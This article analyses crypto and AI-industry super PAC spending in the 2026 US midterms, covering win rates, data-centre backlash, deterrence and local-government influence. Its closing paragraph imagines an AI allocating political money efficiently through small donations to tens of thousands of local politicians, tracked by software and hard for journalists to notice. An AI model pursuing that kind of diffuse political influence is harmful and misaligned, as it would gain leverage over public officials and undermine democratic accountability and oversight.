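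The two networks spent $21.3 million of that sum for or against Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had co-written the state's AI safety law and was running in the Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. *Top races influenced by crypto and AI industry super PAC money* lists $19.2 million spent for Bores and $8.2 million against him by all the groups that Tech Influence Watch tracks, including the two networks. Bores lost, although the groups supporting him spent more than twice as much as those opposing him.

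But Leading the Future didn't clearly win either, because Micah Lasher, who beat Bores, had also campaigned on AI safety. Nathan Calvin, an advocate of AI regulation, pointed out in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that Leading the Future hadn't celebrated the result. He thought the network knew it wasn't responsible for Bores' defeat.

In November both industries did badly in the close races.

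| | Crypto groups | AI groups |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending | $170 million | $79 million |
| Spent on the losing side of competitive general elections | $69.5 million | About $7.6 million |
| Spent on the winning side | $13.5 million | About $2.5 million |

About five sixths of the crypto money and three quarters of the AI money in these races went to the losing side. The crypto figures are White's count of 13 November and include a few long shots. The AI figures are less complete. They are totals from the race-by-race list in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026), which was published the morning after the vote, when four races were undecided. They also include money spent on the same seats in the primaries.

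The crypto industry's most expensive defeat was in Ohio, where it spent $64 million trying to keep the Democrat Sherrod Brown out of the Senate. Among competitive general elections, the AI groups spent the most in South Carolina, where they put more than $4 million behind the Republican Darline Graham. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won the election.

### Why a win rate measures very little

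Fairshake, the main crypto network, told an industry newsletter that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or about 92%. By White's count, it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 that were competitive. A group can raise its win rate by giving small sums to candidates who are certain to win. It has good reason to, because the money may earn some gratitude and a long list of victories may frighten other politicians.

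The industries' losses are just as hard to interpret. White gives the results of 13 competitive general elections. The side that crypto or AI money favoured lost ten and won two, and AI groups were on both sides in the other. If the 12 clear results had been independent coin tosses, ten or more losses would happen only about 2% of the time.

But the industries' ten defeats weren't independent, because all ten losing candidates were Republicans in an election in which Democrats took both houses of Congress. The defeats are therefore closer to one piece of bad luck than to ten. *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Democrats flipped at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts, and won a Senate race in Kansas for the first time since 1932.

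Money may gain votes even for a candidate who loses. Suppose a senator would have lost by six points without outside help and loses by two with it. The money narrowed the margin by four points, which is a very large effect, but a tally of wins and losses would count it as a failure. The Fulcrum's *Elon Musk spent $474M trying to save Congress for Republicans* (2026) makes this mistake when it treats the party's defeat as proof that money can't buy elections, because nobody knows how many seats the Republicans would have lost without Musk.

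Groups also tend to spend most where they expect a close result, so their money goes to the candidates most at risk of losing. A super PAC could measure the effect of its advertisements more accurately by running them in a random selection of similar towns, but it might not want to publish the results.

### How the groups explain their results

Each group interpreted the results in its own favor. In a news article reposted by the advocacy group Encode, Brad Carson, who helps lead Public First, called Bores's loss "a tactical defeat" but a "strategic victory". He argued that the race had shown how much money supporters of AI safety could raise, and that pressure from his network had led OpenAI to distance itself from Leading the Future. After the general election, Public First described the results as a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation, although it too had backed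 losing Republicans.

By July, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future supported had won their primaries and only one had lost, according to a CNBC article reposted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office. But Stan reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

### Whether the money caused a backlash

Voters were angry about the AI industry's data centres. Merchant (2026) reports in *A generative election* that voters rejected data centres in 40 of the 41 local ballot measures on the subject, and that Democrats in more than 130 races for Congress or governor ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres. Hendrix (2026), in *Democrats Target AI, Data Centers, Elon Musk and Big Tech*, collected victory speeches on the same theme, including one in which Brown told supporters, "I do not work for data centers."

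It is less clear that the industry's spending lost its candidates votes. People had other reasons to dislike data centres, including fears about jobs, and would presumably have voted against them even without a super PAC. Hendrix also selected speeches that mentioned technology, so the speeches don't show how often winners brought it up. Landymore (2026), in *Tech Industry in Denial That the Midterms Show Everyone Hates Them*, reports that industry insiders deny the results were a verdict on them.

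The groups' behaviour suggests that they saw a risk. Sledge found that just before the election, only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Campaign-finance observers told him that the networks had realised how unpopular AI was. Their advertisements mostly avoided mentioning AI. Fortune (2026) reports that in the Illinois primaries in March, both industries paid for messages about fighting President Trump and supporting liberal policies, but their involvement still became controversial.

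Avoiding the subject of AI has a drawback for the industry. A candidate who wins by promising to fight Trump has no mandate from voters to deregulate AI, so the group has to rely on the candidate's gratitude or fear.

### The stronger case for money

Money probably has more effect in primaries than in general elections. Far fewer people vote, and the candidates belong to the same party, so voters can't choose by party. As in judicial races, many voters also know little about the candidates. Crypto groups spent $48.5 million on competitive primaries and runoffs, and $30.8 million of it backed winners, a much better record than in November. A win rate doesn't show that the money caused the wins, but primaries weren't subject to a national swing between the parties.

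In a North Carolina primary, Public First spent $1.6 million supporting Representative Valerie Foushee, who led by little more than 1,000 votes and faced a recount, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026). Even at $1,000 per vote, ten times what Chen and colleagues estimated for changing one mind about tuition fees with a video, that money would have won 1,600 votes, more than her lead. In Ohio, $64 million at the same price would win 64,000 votes, or 1.6% of an electorate of perhaps four million.

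The most prominent successes of political spending need careful interpretation. Axios' *How AI, crypto and AIPAC are ending political careers* (2026) reports that a crypto group spent nearly $5 million to unseat Al Green, a long-serving Democrat in Texas. Green lost to Christian Menefee, but Menefee was also a sitting member of Congress, so one incumbent had to lose regardless of the spending.

Spending on one race may also influence politicians in others. *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (NPR, via Michigan Public, 2026) describes AI spending on elections as partly a way to send a message. A group with $10 million can spend it against only a few legislators, but a hundred may worry that they are next. If any of them change their votes, the group's accounts won't show it, because the group spent nothing on them. Kalla and Broockman compare researchers who count only the money spent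 to police who think guns hardly matter in robberies because robbers seldom fire them.

But the threat has to be believable. Juliana Stratton won her Senate primary in Illinois even though Fairshake spent $10.3 million against her, and then won the seat. In Utah, the White House pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator, to drop a bill on AI transparency. He attacked AI super PACs in his campaign for the state senate, won, and said he would keep working on AI policy, Axios reports. White thinks Brown's victory has greatly weakened Fairshake's hold over Congress. Legislators who feel safer as a result might now vote differently, which a study of their votes before and after November could test.

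### What crypto gained after 2024

The best evidence for deterrence is what Congress did after the 2024 election. Fairshake and its allies put about $200 million into that year's campaigns, and they quickly took credit when Brown lost his Ohio seat. In July 2025 Congress passed the GENIUS Act, which created the federal rules the industry had wanted for years for stablecoins, cryptocurrencies meant to hold a fixed value against the dollar.

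The Republicans' victory in 2024 can't fully explain the law, because they held only 53 Senate seats and most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster. Eighteen Democratic senators also voted for it. Some may have remembered what happened to Brown. Others may have thought that stablecoins needed rules, or that a bill with their amendments was better than none.

President Trump also strongly supported the industry, for reasons that had little to do with super PACs. Tech Influence Watch notes that crypto and AI companies have put billions into Trump and his family, while the government dropped enforcement cases and invited industries to write their own rules. If that money mattered more than the campaign spending, the case is evidence about access to one very powerful official rather than about elections.

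The crypto industry also didn't get everything it wanted. White reports in *Crypto super PACs have hundreds of millions ready to spend* that about eight months before the midterms, the industry had already put at least $288 million towards them, and its policy agenda was still incomplete. It wouldn't have needed to spend so much again if it had bought lasting control of Congress.

### The decisions that money moves most

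Money seems to influence policy most when a politician can please a donor without annoying anybody else. Few people have an opinion on how much a stablecoin issuer should hold in reserve, so a senator who sides with the industry loses almost no votes. Voters care more about data centres, which can change a town's electricity bills and landscape.

Local government offers many such decisions. In *Returns to Political Contribution in Housing Markets*, Yu (2020) compared property developers who had donated to narrow winners of mayoral elections with those who had donated to narrow losers. Giving around $1,000 to the winner raised a developer's sales of new construction by 12%. The paper is preliminary, but the result is plausible because city governments have a lot of control over building permits, which matter a great deal to developers but very little to most voters.

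That is a far larger effect than Fowler and colleagues allow for national companies. The two aren't directly comparable, because a small developer may depend on one city, while a large company's value depends on many things that no single member of Congress controls.

The AI industry had put more than $20 million into state races by August, mostly from Meta and Google, according to the Arizona Capitol Times (2026). State legislators write many of the laws that AI companies care about, and their campaigns are usually cheaper and get less press coverage than campaigns for Congress.

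Money therefore probably has the most influence on permits, technical rules and access to officials, followed by low-turnout primaries, and the least on well-publicised general elections and issues on which voters already have strong views. An AI that allocated political money well would presumably avoid races like Ohio's. The $64 million spent there would have paid for 40 campaigns the size of Public First's in North Carolina, or for $1,000 donations to 64,000 local politicians. Software could keep track of that many recipients, though most donors could not. But donations on that scale would have to appear in public records, and a journalist who noticed the pattern could turn obscure decisions into a national story.
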